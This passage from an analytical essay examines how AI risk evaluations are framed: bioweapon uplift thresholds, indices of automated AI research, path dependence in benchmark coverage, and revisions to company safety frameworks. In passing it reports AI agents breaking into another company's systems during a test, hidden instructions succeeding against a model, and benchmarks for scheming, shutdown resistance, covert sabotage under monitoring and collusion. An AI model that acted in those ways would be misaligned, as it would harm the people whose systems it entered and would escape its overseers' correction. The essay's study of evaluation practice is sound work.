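In the first trial, novices' success rate rises from 5% to 10%, which meets a threshold of "twice the baseline" but not one of "10 points more". In the second, technicians' rate rises from 40% to 60%, which meets only the "10 points more" threshold. Both trials meet a threshold of 2 on the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success in each trial's two groups. Novices' odds rise from 5:95 to 10:90, a ratio of about 2.1, and technicians' odds rise from 40:60 to 60:40, a ratio of 2.25.

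None of these scales includes the facts that determine which result is worse. If there are a million novices and 10,000 technicians, the model enables 50,000 more novices to succeed (5 percent) but only 2,000 more technicians (20 percent). The technicians could still be the greater concern if they were far more likely to attempt an attack.

Ratio and difference thresholds also each work poorly at some baselines. Success cannot double from a baseline above 50 percent. In Hong and colleagues' cell culture task, 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded, so no model could have met a "twice the baseline" threshold. The observed rise was 13.5 points, a ratio of about 1.25, and would have exceeded a 10-point threshold if evaluators had ignored the statistical uncertainty. When success is rare, a difference threshold can miss a large relative increase. A rise from 0.5 to 5 percent is tenfold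 but adds only 4.5 points.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, proposes a threshold for the difference a model makes. A randomised trial must find that the model enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. The model must also help produce attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. Righetti, who later worked on Hong and colleagues' trial, estimates that meeting both conditions without new safeguards would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to about 1 percent. The higher figure is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent.

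His model divides people into three groups. The share able to make such a virus in a laboratory rises from 20 to 40 percent among about 150,000 biologists with doctorates, from 1 to 11 percent among 20 million graduates, and from 0.1 to 1 percent among 200 million others. That adds about 30,000 biologists, 2 million graduates and 1.8 million others, almost none of whom would attempt an attack. The choice of scale matters most for the last group. A 10-point threshold applied to the general public would miss the change, because the success rate rises by less than one percentage point even though the number of capable people increases tenfold.

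Righetti's approach has the advantage of connecting a test result to an estimate of harm. A threshold of "twice" or "10 points" is only a round number until someone estimates the harm that would follow from reaching it.

### How much AI research is automated

Developers face the same choices when they describe a different danger, that AI systems will take over the work of building their successors. Progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. Shevlane and colleagues' list already combined two versions of this concern, a model that could build new AI systems from scratch and an assistant that could make developers significantly more productive. Evaluators test for the first by measuring what a model can do without people, and for the second by measuring how much faster people work with it.

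The distinction became important when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the risk report completed in February 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It also thought that Anthropic's survey on the use of its model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

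In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, the AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude reached at least level 3 for more than 90 percent of the work and level 4 for 26 percent, up from less than 1 percent in February. It did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. The index gives a figure of over 90 percent, 26 percent or zero, depending on which level is used as the threshold.

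None of these figures measures the pace of progress. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, automating a large share of the work may produce only a small gain in speed. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest continues as before, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If Claude's 26 percent of the work had taken 26 percent of the time and now took none, the whole would be only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI doubled the speed of 90 percent of the work, the whole would be about 1.8 times as fast.

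The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. The company could therefore truthfully report both that Claude led 26 percent of its research and that there had been no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A regulator who described the danger as machines replacing researchers might intervene at 26 percent, while one who described it as runaway acceleration and set the threshold at a sustained doubling would have no reason to.

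Measures of speed need a unit too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Code is an input to research, and eight times as much code need not produce eight times the progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, instead uses an index that combines many benchmarks. It suggests that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in the two months before its Claude Mythos Preview model, which is three times the normal pace. If the other ten months of the year were normal, the year would contain 16 months' worth of progress, only a third more than usual. Whether the pace has doubled, and whether the doubling is "sustained", depends on the period the evaluator chooses.

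If the main concern is whether people can still supervise the work, other figures matter more. Raj reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These numbers could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors miss a lot, and the research index cannot show which is true.

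The index also has weaknesses. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the measure from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is large enough that some real change seems likely, but the exact figure deserves less confidence.

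### Whether convenience chose the tests

Ease of measurement, one of the rival explanations, could also account for these tests. Practical limits shaped the biological studies. OpenAI kept its sample to 100 people because of cost, time and the danger of teaching more participants about biological threats. Security rules limited sessions to five hours. The company used separate tasks with known answers because these were easier to score, and it did not test whether anyone could put the answers into practice in a laboratory.

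However, convenience was probably not OpenAI's main consideration. It rejected an automated benchmark, which would have been easier to run, because a malicious user could rephrase questions and correct the model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues used a much more demanding method, eight weeks of supervised laboratory work, for a question that written tests could not answer. In both cases, researchers chose a more difficult measurement because it was closer to the danger they had described.

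Anthropic gave a similar reason for publishing internal figures. Benchmarks of research skills already existed, but the company argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also describes existing benchmarks as insufficient for measuring automated AI research. It adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily. Companies therefore partly determine what outsiders can measure by choosing what to disclose.

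These cases are evidence that organisations did not choose their tests for convenience alone, but they do not show that the descriptions came first. Organisations write their accounts after making their decisions, and may make the process look more orderly than it was. They may also prefer descriptions they know how to test. OpenAI chose to focus on access rather than new threats because it considered access more immediate, but access was also easier to test, since experts can mark answers about known procedures against a rubric.

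Most plausibly, the description mainly influenced the comparison and the choice of participants, while practical limits determined the sample size, the duration and the use of substitute tasks. Convenience may have had its greatest effect on the risks these programmes never tested. Shevlane and colleagues considered structural risks, which depend on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, to be important, but they proposed no tests for them because testing a model reveals less about them.

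## How path dependence arises in evaluation practice

Path dependence could explain why a test stays in use after its designers have forgotten the description that prompted it. The economic historian Paul David made the idea well known in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use, so the layout survived after its original advantages had gone. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled competition between technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them, and showed that small, early chance events can decide which one dominates the market. In 2000, the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that politics is especially prone to path dependence, because lawmakers often make rules hard to change and people struggle to tell which policy caused which result.

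Together, these accounts give three conditions for calling a practice path dependent: an early step could have gone otherwise, each step made further steps in the same direction more likely, and the practice has become hard to abandon. The practice is locked in when abandoning it would take more money or effort than the people who could change it are willing to spend.

A practice can also last for good reasons. Suppose a laboratory has tested its models for leaks of personal data with the same 500 questions since 2022. If leaks still matter and the questions still detect them, the laboratory would probably have arrived at a similar test from any sensible starting point, so the first condition fails. The laboratory may also want to know whether this year's model leaks less than last year's, and it can't learn that from new questions if it can no longer run the old model. Comparability is a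 sound reason to keep a test, but it also reinforces the practice, because each year of use adds results to compare against. A series of sensible yearly decisions can therefore leave the laboratory, after ten years, with a test that nobody would choose today.

Some writers use the term "path dependence" more loosely. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, argues that the way policymakers measure risk determines which evidence, harms and experts count. He describes a "path dependency" towards numerical measures, which he says arises because programmers need rules they can express in code. His example does not meet the first condition, because programmers' needs would push policy towards numbers whatever the first step had been.

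### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a simple mathematical model of self-reinforcement. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. In evaluation, red could represent tests for biological misuse and blue tests for privacy leaks, with each draw determining what the next test covers.

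If the first *k* draws are all red, the urn contains *k* + 1 red balls and one blue ball. The share of red is then (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), and this is also its expected share in the long run. The reason is that one more draw leaves the share unchanged on average. If *r* of *n* balls are red, the expected share after the next draw is

(*r*/*n*) × (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *r*/*n*) × *r*/(*n* + 1) = *r*/*n*.

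A single red draw at the start raises the expected long-run share of red from 1/2 to 2/3. Three in a row, which happens a quarter of the time (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), raises it to 4/5, and nine in a row raises it to 10/11. Later draws matter much less. When the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, another red draw raises the expected share only from 50 to about 50.5 percent.

These figures are averages over many possible histories, and each urn settles at its own share of red. After three red draws, red has a 15/16 chance of ending up with more than half of the urn, and blue has a 1/16 chance of overtaking it. An early lead in this model makes an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it, as the moderate reading of the claim about early framings requires.

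The urn model also assumes that new tests are divided in exact proportion to past tests. The ratio of new tests between two areas could instead equal the ratio of past tests raised to some power. The table shows the results for a past split of 80 to 20.

| Response to past share | Power | First area's expected share of new tests | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than proportional | 0.5 | 67% | The early lead fades and the split approaches 50 to 50 |
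| Proportional | 1 | 80% | The split settles at a level that depends heavily on the early draws |
| More than proportional | 2 | 94% | One area gets almost all new tests |

A research manager who guarantees every recognised risk a minimum budget responds less than proportionally to early differences between risks. When everyone in a field picks the most popular test so that they can compare results, the response is more than proportional, and small early differences could almost entirely determine which test prevails.

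Organisations can change course more easily than an urn model implies. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen objected that keyboard-style models of politics treat the first choice as too open and everything after it as too fixed. An evaluation team can decide on any day to spend next year's budget elsewhere. People also sometimes start testing for a risk that nobody had listed, whereas a colour missing from the urn at the start never appears later.

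### Findings and search effort

Funders may give more weight to the number of problems found in an area than to the number of tests run there. This can still preserve the original split of tests between areas, although it seems more rational. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 tests, 80 for biological misuse and 20 for privacy leaks, and finds a problem in 10 percent of the tests in each area. It has eight findings in the first area and two in the second. If it divides next year's 100 tests in proportion to these findings, it will again run 80 and 20. Both areas have the same rate of problems per test, so the difference in findings comes entirely from the original split.

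*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analyses this feedback. Some police forces use software that sends officers where past records show the most crime. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and those records lead the software to send them back. The paper uses an urn model to show that a district with a slightly higher crime rate could end up with nearly all the patrols. Its correction gives less weight to crimes that officers discover in districts where the software was already likely to send them. Evaluators can apply the same idea by dividing the number of findings by the number of tests.

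Funding areas in proportion to their findings can correct a bad split if the neglected area has a higher rate of problems, but it does so slowly and then overcorrects. If 15 percent of the privacy tests found problems, the first year would produce eight findings in biological misuse and three in privacy, and the next split would be about 73 to 27. It would take four reallocations for privacy to receive more than half of the tests. After ten, biological misuse would receive only about six tests in 100, although one in ten would still find a problem. An area that starts with no tests produces no findings, so it never receives any funding.

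The corrected figure has weaknesses too. Two findings in 20 tests are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 30 percent, while eight in 80 narrow the range to about 5 to 19 percent. The laboratory therefore knows less about the less-tested area, which is a reason to test it more. A low rate in a well-tested area may mean that developers have already fixed the easy problems. Findings in one area may also matter far more than findings in another.

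Part of that difference is how often the problem would come up in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how common that request is in real conversations. In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 percent of requests about self-harm and 4.9 percent of hateful or toxic requests, a little over twice the rate. Hateful requests were also 2.8 times as common in a collection of real chats, so the estimated exposure was about six times as high. This calculation leaves out severity, and a single bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than many hateful ones.

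### What keeps a test in use

A good test takes a lot of work to write but comparatively little to run again. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported. All five used MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Researchers also often reuse old tests to measure something new. For example, SafeAgents, a 2025 project on how the design of multi-agent systems affects their safety, ran those systems on four existing benchmarks.

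Staff also become better at the tests they already run. An evaluator who has spent three years hiding malicious instructions in web pages will write the next such attack quickly, but may not know how to measure whether a chatbot gradually changes its users' beliefs. Managers who hire people skilled at writing these attacks will find it easier to plan more tests that use them.

A test becomes more useful each time someone publishes a score on it, because later models can be compared with more earlier ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) recommends a common set of 8 to 10 benchmarks so that researchers can compare models and follow progress over time. This would fix a real problem, because developers of agent benchmarks currently use many incompatible scores. It would also make the chosen benchmarks harder to abandon. The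 set would cover the survey's ten risk categories, and anyone concerned about a risk outside them would have to persuade others to expand an established standard.

Rules can fix a category more firmly than habit does. Budish describes how the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act let the Commission add a new use of AI to the list of high-risk systems only if it belonged to one of eight existing categories and posed at least as much risk as the systems already covered. The first list thus became the standard for judging later candidates. Once a law or code names a category, researchers also have a reason to build tools around it. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, organised 19 public benchmarks under the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological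 and nuclear weapons (CBRN), cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

People can also become attached to an instrument and look for problems to apply it to. In their study of emissions trading, the policy researchers Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons called such a group an instrument constituency. Economists, consultants, think tanks and businesses developed and promoted emissions trading, partly because they stood to gain work and influence as it spread. Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett later wrote of solutions that "chase" problems. An AI evaluation firm specialising in red-teaming would have a similar reason to describe each new danger as something red-teaming can find. The test would then influence how the risk is described, which is the reverse of the claim that early framings shape later tests. None of the coverage studies below examined who promoted which test, so for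 AI this remains a conjecture.

Particular agent benchmarks do not yet seem to be locked in. Li and colleagues counted two benchmarks for the safety of AI agents in 2023 and 40 by early 2026, and the creators of new ones kept inventing their own measures. Researchers may be more attached to general ways of designing them, which they can keep even when they switch from one benchmark to another. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 place the agent in a simplified, isolated environment, 28 use fixed rules to score what it did, and 26 give it only a limited set of tools.

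### What public benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks are concentrated in a few areas, as would be expected if early choices reinforced themselves, but the reasons are less clear. Prandi and colleagues sorted the 194,955 questions in six benchmarks by the 13 capabilities and nine propensities in the EU's code of practice, allowing a question to belong to several categories. They used a language model to do the sorting, after checking it against human judgements on a sample of 597 questions.

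On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's questions concerned a tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false information as fact, and 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. The headline percentages in earlier versions of the paper were shares of all the questions together, 53.7 percent for hallucination and 28.9 percent for discriminatory bias. Averaging across benchmarks, which keeps the largest from dominating, lowers the figure for bias to 17.2 percent and moves it from second to third place. The questions were the same, so this difference comes entirely from how the percentages were calculated.

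Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber capabilities, 17 concerned CBRN weapons and five concerned autonomy. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research, or collusion or conflict between AI systems. Prandi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to historical concerns and methodological convenience. They argue that before highly autonomous models existed, researchers concentrated on failures they had already seen, such as bias and misinformation.

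That explanation is plausible, but the counts support it only weakly. More than 80 percent of the questions classed as testing hallucination came from MMLU, whose creators set out to test knowledge. Prandi and colleagues class a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so even history exam questions can count as tests of a safety risk. We can therefore infer little from the total about how anyone had described the risk. BBQ is a better example of a deliberate choice, because its creators designed it to measure social bias. It supplied 96.4 percent of the questions on bias, so its nine protected characteristics and largely Western understanding of discrimination determine most of what the collection measures on that subject.

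The near-absence of questions on weapons also depends on which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. Their review found that OpenAI and Anthropic reported results from SecureBio, a biology benchmark, but the researchers did not include it among the six they analysed. They did include Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the five companies had reported, to see whether newer tests did better. Their results therefore describe six widely known question sets, not everything developers measured in 2025.

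Yu and colleagues reviewed a much broader group of 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Another 33 searched for new forms of a risk that researchers partly understood. Five tested problems that were well documented in other research but seldom treated as safety concerns, and two could reveal behaviour nobody had foreseen. About 89 percent of the 210 used fixed data, and 79 percent relied mainly on the share of responses that passed or failed. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

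Most of this pattern would arise even without path dependence. It is hard to write a test for a danger that nobody has imagined, so the gap between 170 and two is not surprising in itself. The group of five is more revealing. Machine learning researchers have long studied how models fail on data unlike their training data, and they know how to measure these failures, yet this work has rarely entered safety benchmarks. One possible reason is that these researchers described the problem as poor performance, and the people who later built safety tests belonged to a different research community.

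Li and colleagues found a similar gap among benchmarks for agents. They counted how many of their 40 benchmarks had each risk as a main subject, and some benchmarks counted towards more than one risk.

| Risk | Benchmarks with this main subject |
|---|---|
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Corrupted memory or stored data | 7 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Privacy | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in data | 5 |
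| Misuse of tools | 5 |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | 4 |
| Harm to the agent's surroundings | 3 |
| Robustness | 0 |

Robustness here includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone rephrases the same request. Seven benchmarks touched on it, but none had it as a main subject. Li and colleagues considered only benchmarks that explicitly measure safety, security or alignment, so their table would omit a robustness test whose creators did not call it a safety test. The lack of benchmarks focused on robustness may therefore partly reflect how creators labeled their tests. One author assigned most of the categories, and language models checked for possible errors. Other researchers might have drawn some boundaries differently.

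The number of benchmarks is a poor measure of how well they cover a risk. All nine benchmarks on interaction between agents use isolated environments and limited tools, and none tests how one agent's error spreads through a system. The six benchmarks on memory all concern deliberate attacks, and none tests whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when it shortens its own record of a long task, which can happen without an attacker.

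A later subject has overtaken an early one, so the field's growth does not look like a simple urn model, in which early subjects tend to attract more of the later benchmarks. MACHIAVELLI, one of the earliest benchmarks in the survey, appeared in 2023 and tested whether agents in text-based games acted unethically to gain rewards. By early 2026, only four of the 40 benchmarks focused on misaligned goals, while nine focused on interaction between agents, for which the survey lists no benchmark before 2024. Tests of an agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, first appeared in 2025, and there were six by early 2026. These tests are still a small minority, compared with 17 benchmarks in which the danger comes from a user's request or from malicious material in the environment, but researchers were evidently able to open new areas within a year or two.

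The choice of tests can affect which systems seem safe. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found that agreement between the resulting rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). GPT-5.4 was among the safest models when users made harmful requests (an unsafe score of 0.04), but in another benchmark hidden instructions succeeded against it every time. Grok 4.20 did worst on the first of these benchmarks (0.74) and best on the second (0.40). A regulator's view of which company had the bigger problem would depend on which of the two benchmarks it used.

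The overall agreement score is less reliable than these two comparisons because ten of the 12 models scored zero on one of the four benchmarks, so that benchmark could hardly rank them. With so few benchmarks, the analysis could also have missed moderate agreement. It supports the narrower conclusion that a good result on one risk does not make it safe to skip testing for another.

### Whether unpublished company tests fill the gaps

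Companies test for some of the risks that the six benchmarks omit. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers run specialised and often confidential evaluations, some of them with outside organisations such as METR and Apollo. Some company work is public, such as OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats and Anthropic's index of automated AI research. A count of zero benchmark questions on automated research therefore does not mean that nobody measured it.

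Public tests also exist for several of the missing subjects. Li and colleagues list RepliBench for self-replication, SHADE-Arena for covert sabotage under monitoring, and ColludeBench and Colosseum for collusion between agents. By September 2026, Emmerson and colleagues could assemble public benchmarks for all four systemic risks in the EU's code, though they call the coverage uneven and warn that some harms may be poorly represented or absent.

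Outsiders cannot tell how much the confidential tests add. Emmerson and colleagues note that companies usually decide internally which benchmarks to report and how to combine the results. A company may have tested a neglected risk thoroughly and kept the results secret because they would help attackers. Or it may have organised its confidential tests around the same few categories as its public ones, using the same staff. Prandi and colleagues argue that secret tests cannot close a gap in public accountability, since nobody outside can check them. They are right about accountability, but the risks themselves may still have been tested.

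### Whether lasting tests are inferior ones

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that lasting practices are often not inferior ones. They disputed the evidence that other keyboard layouts were much faster than QWERTY, and pointed out that anyone who could demonstrate a large improvement would have a reason to sell it. They distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early choices determine the outcome, but the outcome is no worse than the alternatives. In the second, people make a reasonable choice with the information they have and later regret it. In the third, people end up with an inferior practice even though a better one was known and worth its cost. Liebowitz and Margolis considered third-degree cases very rare in private markets.

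Their objection applies to many of the patterns in AI evaluation. Using written questions before agents existed was at most second-degree path dependence, because nobody could have tested the behaviour of systems that had not been built. An 80 to 20 split in coverage between two risks is also not a mistake if the first is four times as important. Unequal coverage is a failure only if a different allocation would have been better, and none of the three reviews estimated the best allocation.

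The argument that markets correct bad standards is weaker for tests than for keyboards. A typist notices that a keyboard is slow, and a company that sells a faster one can profit. But an evaluator whose test misses a danger gets the same reassuring result as one whose system is safe. The error may become visible only after an accident, and the people harmed may have had no part in choosing the test. Pierson similarly argued that politics has nothing that corrects mistakes as quickly as prices and competition can.

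The failure to repeat tests with different wording comes closest to third-degree path dependence. Researchers have long known that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, and rephrasing existing questions takes relatively little work. Yet most benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review used fixed data, and Li and colleagues found none devoted to robustness. Emmerson and colleagues reworded 1,188 existing items in several ways and placed them in simulated workplace scenarios. Scoring each of the 18 models by its worst result on each item, rather than its average, lowered their safety scores by 14 to 37 points on a 100-point scale.

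Part of that fall is arithmetic, since the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. A human rater judged that 17 percent of a sample of the altered items no longer tested the same harm as the original. The result still suggests that evaluators could learn more from their existing questions with modest effort. It does not show why so few had done so. They may have wanted to keep scores comparable with those of earlier models, but other reasons are possible.

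## Which early categories and thresholds lasted in company frameworks and law

Since 2023, the largest AI developers have published safety frameworks in which each company names the dangers it will test for and the steps it will take if a model reaches a stated level. Legislators have since written similar lists of dangers, and some numerical thresholds, into law. These documents carry dates, so readers can check which early choices survived and what reasons people gave for changing the others.

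### OpenAI's four categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below.

OpenAI's stated reasons for this list were largely practical. Separate categories would let specialists design tests and safeguards for their own field, and a rise in one category would be enough to trigger action. OpenAI also wanted a compact list, and acknowledged grouping some risks for "operational efficiencies". It called its thresholds speculative and promised to keep looking for dangers it had missed.

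In April 2025, OpenAI revised its categories. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked" categories, which the company measures for every release the framework covers: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A new list of "research" categories contains dangers that OpenAI promised to study but for which it set no capability thresholds. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this list, along with autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and resist shutdown. It removed persuasion from the framework.

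OpenAI gave a different reason for each change. It said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that its own account of how autonomous replication would cause harm was not yet mature. It made self-improvement a separate category because it considered this a distinct risk that needed its own tests. It said persuasion did not meet the framework's new definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

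Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported this last change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI gave a narrower explanation. OpenAI said it still prohibited political manipulation with its products and investigated misuse, but would handle these problems through other policies.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, a blog critical of AI companies, called the new version's structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside OpenAI, which the old version had covered in one sentence. The blog still considered the safeguards against misalignment totally inadequate.

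### How the thresholds changed

Several thresholds kept much of their 2023 wording. In cybersecurity, a model originally reached the critical level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 OpenAI changed the scope to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is a lower bar and easier to check. The description of the danger still refers to exploits for "all software", apparently left over from the first version. OpenAI also kept a second way to reach the critical level, which is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

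The revision mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI first classed a model as critical, a category dating from 2023. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under a literal reading of the 2023 wording, "many" systems would not have been enough, although Astra might have qualified through the other route.

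In biology, the revision strengthened the early emphasis on novices. In 2023, a model reached the high level if it could help an expert develop a new threat or help someone with basic training create any CBRN threat. Since 2025, only helping novices with known biological or chemical threats has counted as high. Helping experts counts at the critical level, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. The old medium level covered helping experts with known threats, but OpenAI abolished the low and medium levels because it had not used them in its operations.

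OpenAI also set a fixed date for its baseline. The 2023 framework compared models with existing resources such as textbooks and search engines, while the 2025 version compares them with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, the baseline would rise as AI became part of ordinary internet searches, and each new model might seem to add little to it.

The company replaced a critical threshold for AI research that a single achievement could have met with one that includes a measure of speed. In 2023, one example of critical capability was a model that could independently find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency. Under the 2025 version, the threshold is either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

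OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test and Astra had shown signs of critical capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated back to 2023. That fairly describes the critical thresholds for cybersecurity and biology, but not the list of categories. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. Two weeks later, it was still applying the April 2025 version to Astra.

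OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups safeguards by whether a model is in research, internal use or public release. If the rewritten framework does the same, its list of categories may matter less, because a sealed test environment restricts a model whichever danger the environment was designed for.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 the company widened biosecurity to all CBRN weapons and added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model might deliberately undermine human control. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to cause severe harm. It said this addition came from its research on how generative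 AI manipulates people.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, focused on two main risks, catastrophic misuse and autonomous models. The second version, in October 2024, set thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research. It replaced the threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. Cyber operations remained under investigation without a formal threshold.

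Version 3, released in February 2026, changed how Anthropic would respond to dangers more than which dangers it listed. The company introduced regular risk reports and safety roadmaps, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

| Company and date | Kept | Dropped, added or redefined | Stated reason |
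|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons | Persuasion dropped | Outside the definition of severe harm |
| | | Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to research list | Full study requires classified information |
| | | Autonomy split; self-improvement tracked, replication moved to research list | Self-improvement is a distinct risk with its own tests; account of replication immature |
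| OpenAI, May 2026 (legal framework) | Cybersecurity; CBRN weapons | Harmful manipulation and loss of control added | Legal requirements |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; AI research | Biosecurity widened to CBRN; deceptive alignment added | Need to prepare for models that undermine human control |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN weapons; cybersecurity; AI research | Harmful manipulation added | New research on manipulation |
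| Anthropic, October 2024 | CBRN weapons | Replication threshold replaced by a checkpoint; AI research threshold added | Reaching the checkpoint should lead to more testing first |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Concern with weapons and AI research | Unconditional pledge to pause dropped | One company's pause may not help if others continue |

The three companies gradually paid more attention to AI systems that do AI research, and two of them gave autonomous replication a smaller role. Imitation could explain this, since OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing risks and that it had adopted reports similar to Anthropic's. But all three companies saw their models become much better at programming during these years, so they had good reason to reach the same conclusion separately.

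### The rule that a risk must be measurable

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI considers a risk measurable if the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.

This rule could become circular if a risk without a test cannot become a tracked category, because untracked risks have a weaker claim on the people and money needed to develop tests. The wording requires only that OpenAI be able to construct a test, not that it already have one, but the standard may be stricter in practice. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as established areas where the company has "mature evaluations".

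The argument for the rule is that a threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. A company that promises to stop at a level no one can measure can always claim to be below it, so it has promised very little. OpenAI also designed the research list to address the circularity. It committed to improving the accounts of harm and the tests for the risks on the list, and said those risks could become tracked categories later.

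OpenAI had not promoted any of its research categories by September 2026, when the April 2025 version of its framework still applied. Sixteen months is not long for difficult research, but OpenAI has no deadline to either promote a research category or explain why it has not. A company could therefore study a danger indefinitely without accepting a duty to act on it.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of the rule's drawback. OpenAI judged that nuclear risks were probably much more severe than radiological ones, but it removed both from the tracked list, mainly because outsiders cannot study weapons development properly. But whether a risk can be measured depends on who measures it. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff can use classified knowledge to assess Anthropic's models. Such an arrangement may not produce results that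 a company can publish, but it shows that a private company need not stop tracking a risk just because it cannot run the test alone.

OpenAI removed its persuasion category on grounds of severity, so persuasion is a poorer example than critics sometimes suggest. The company had already tested for persuasion, evidently because the category existed. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o as borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, and it later compared its reasoning models' arguments with those of people on an internet debating forum.

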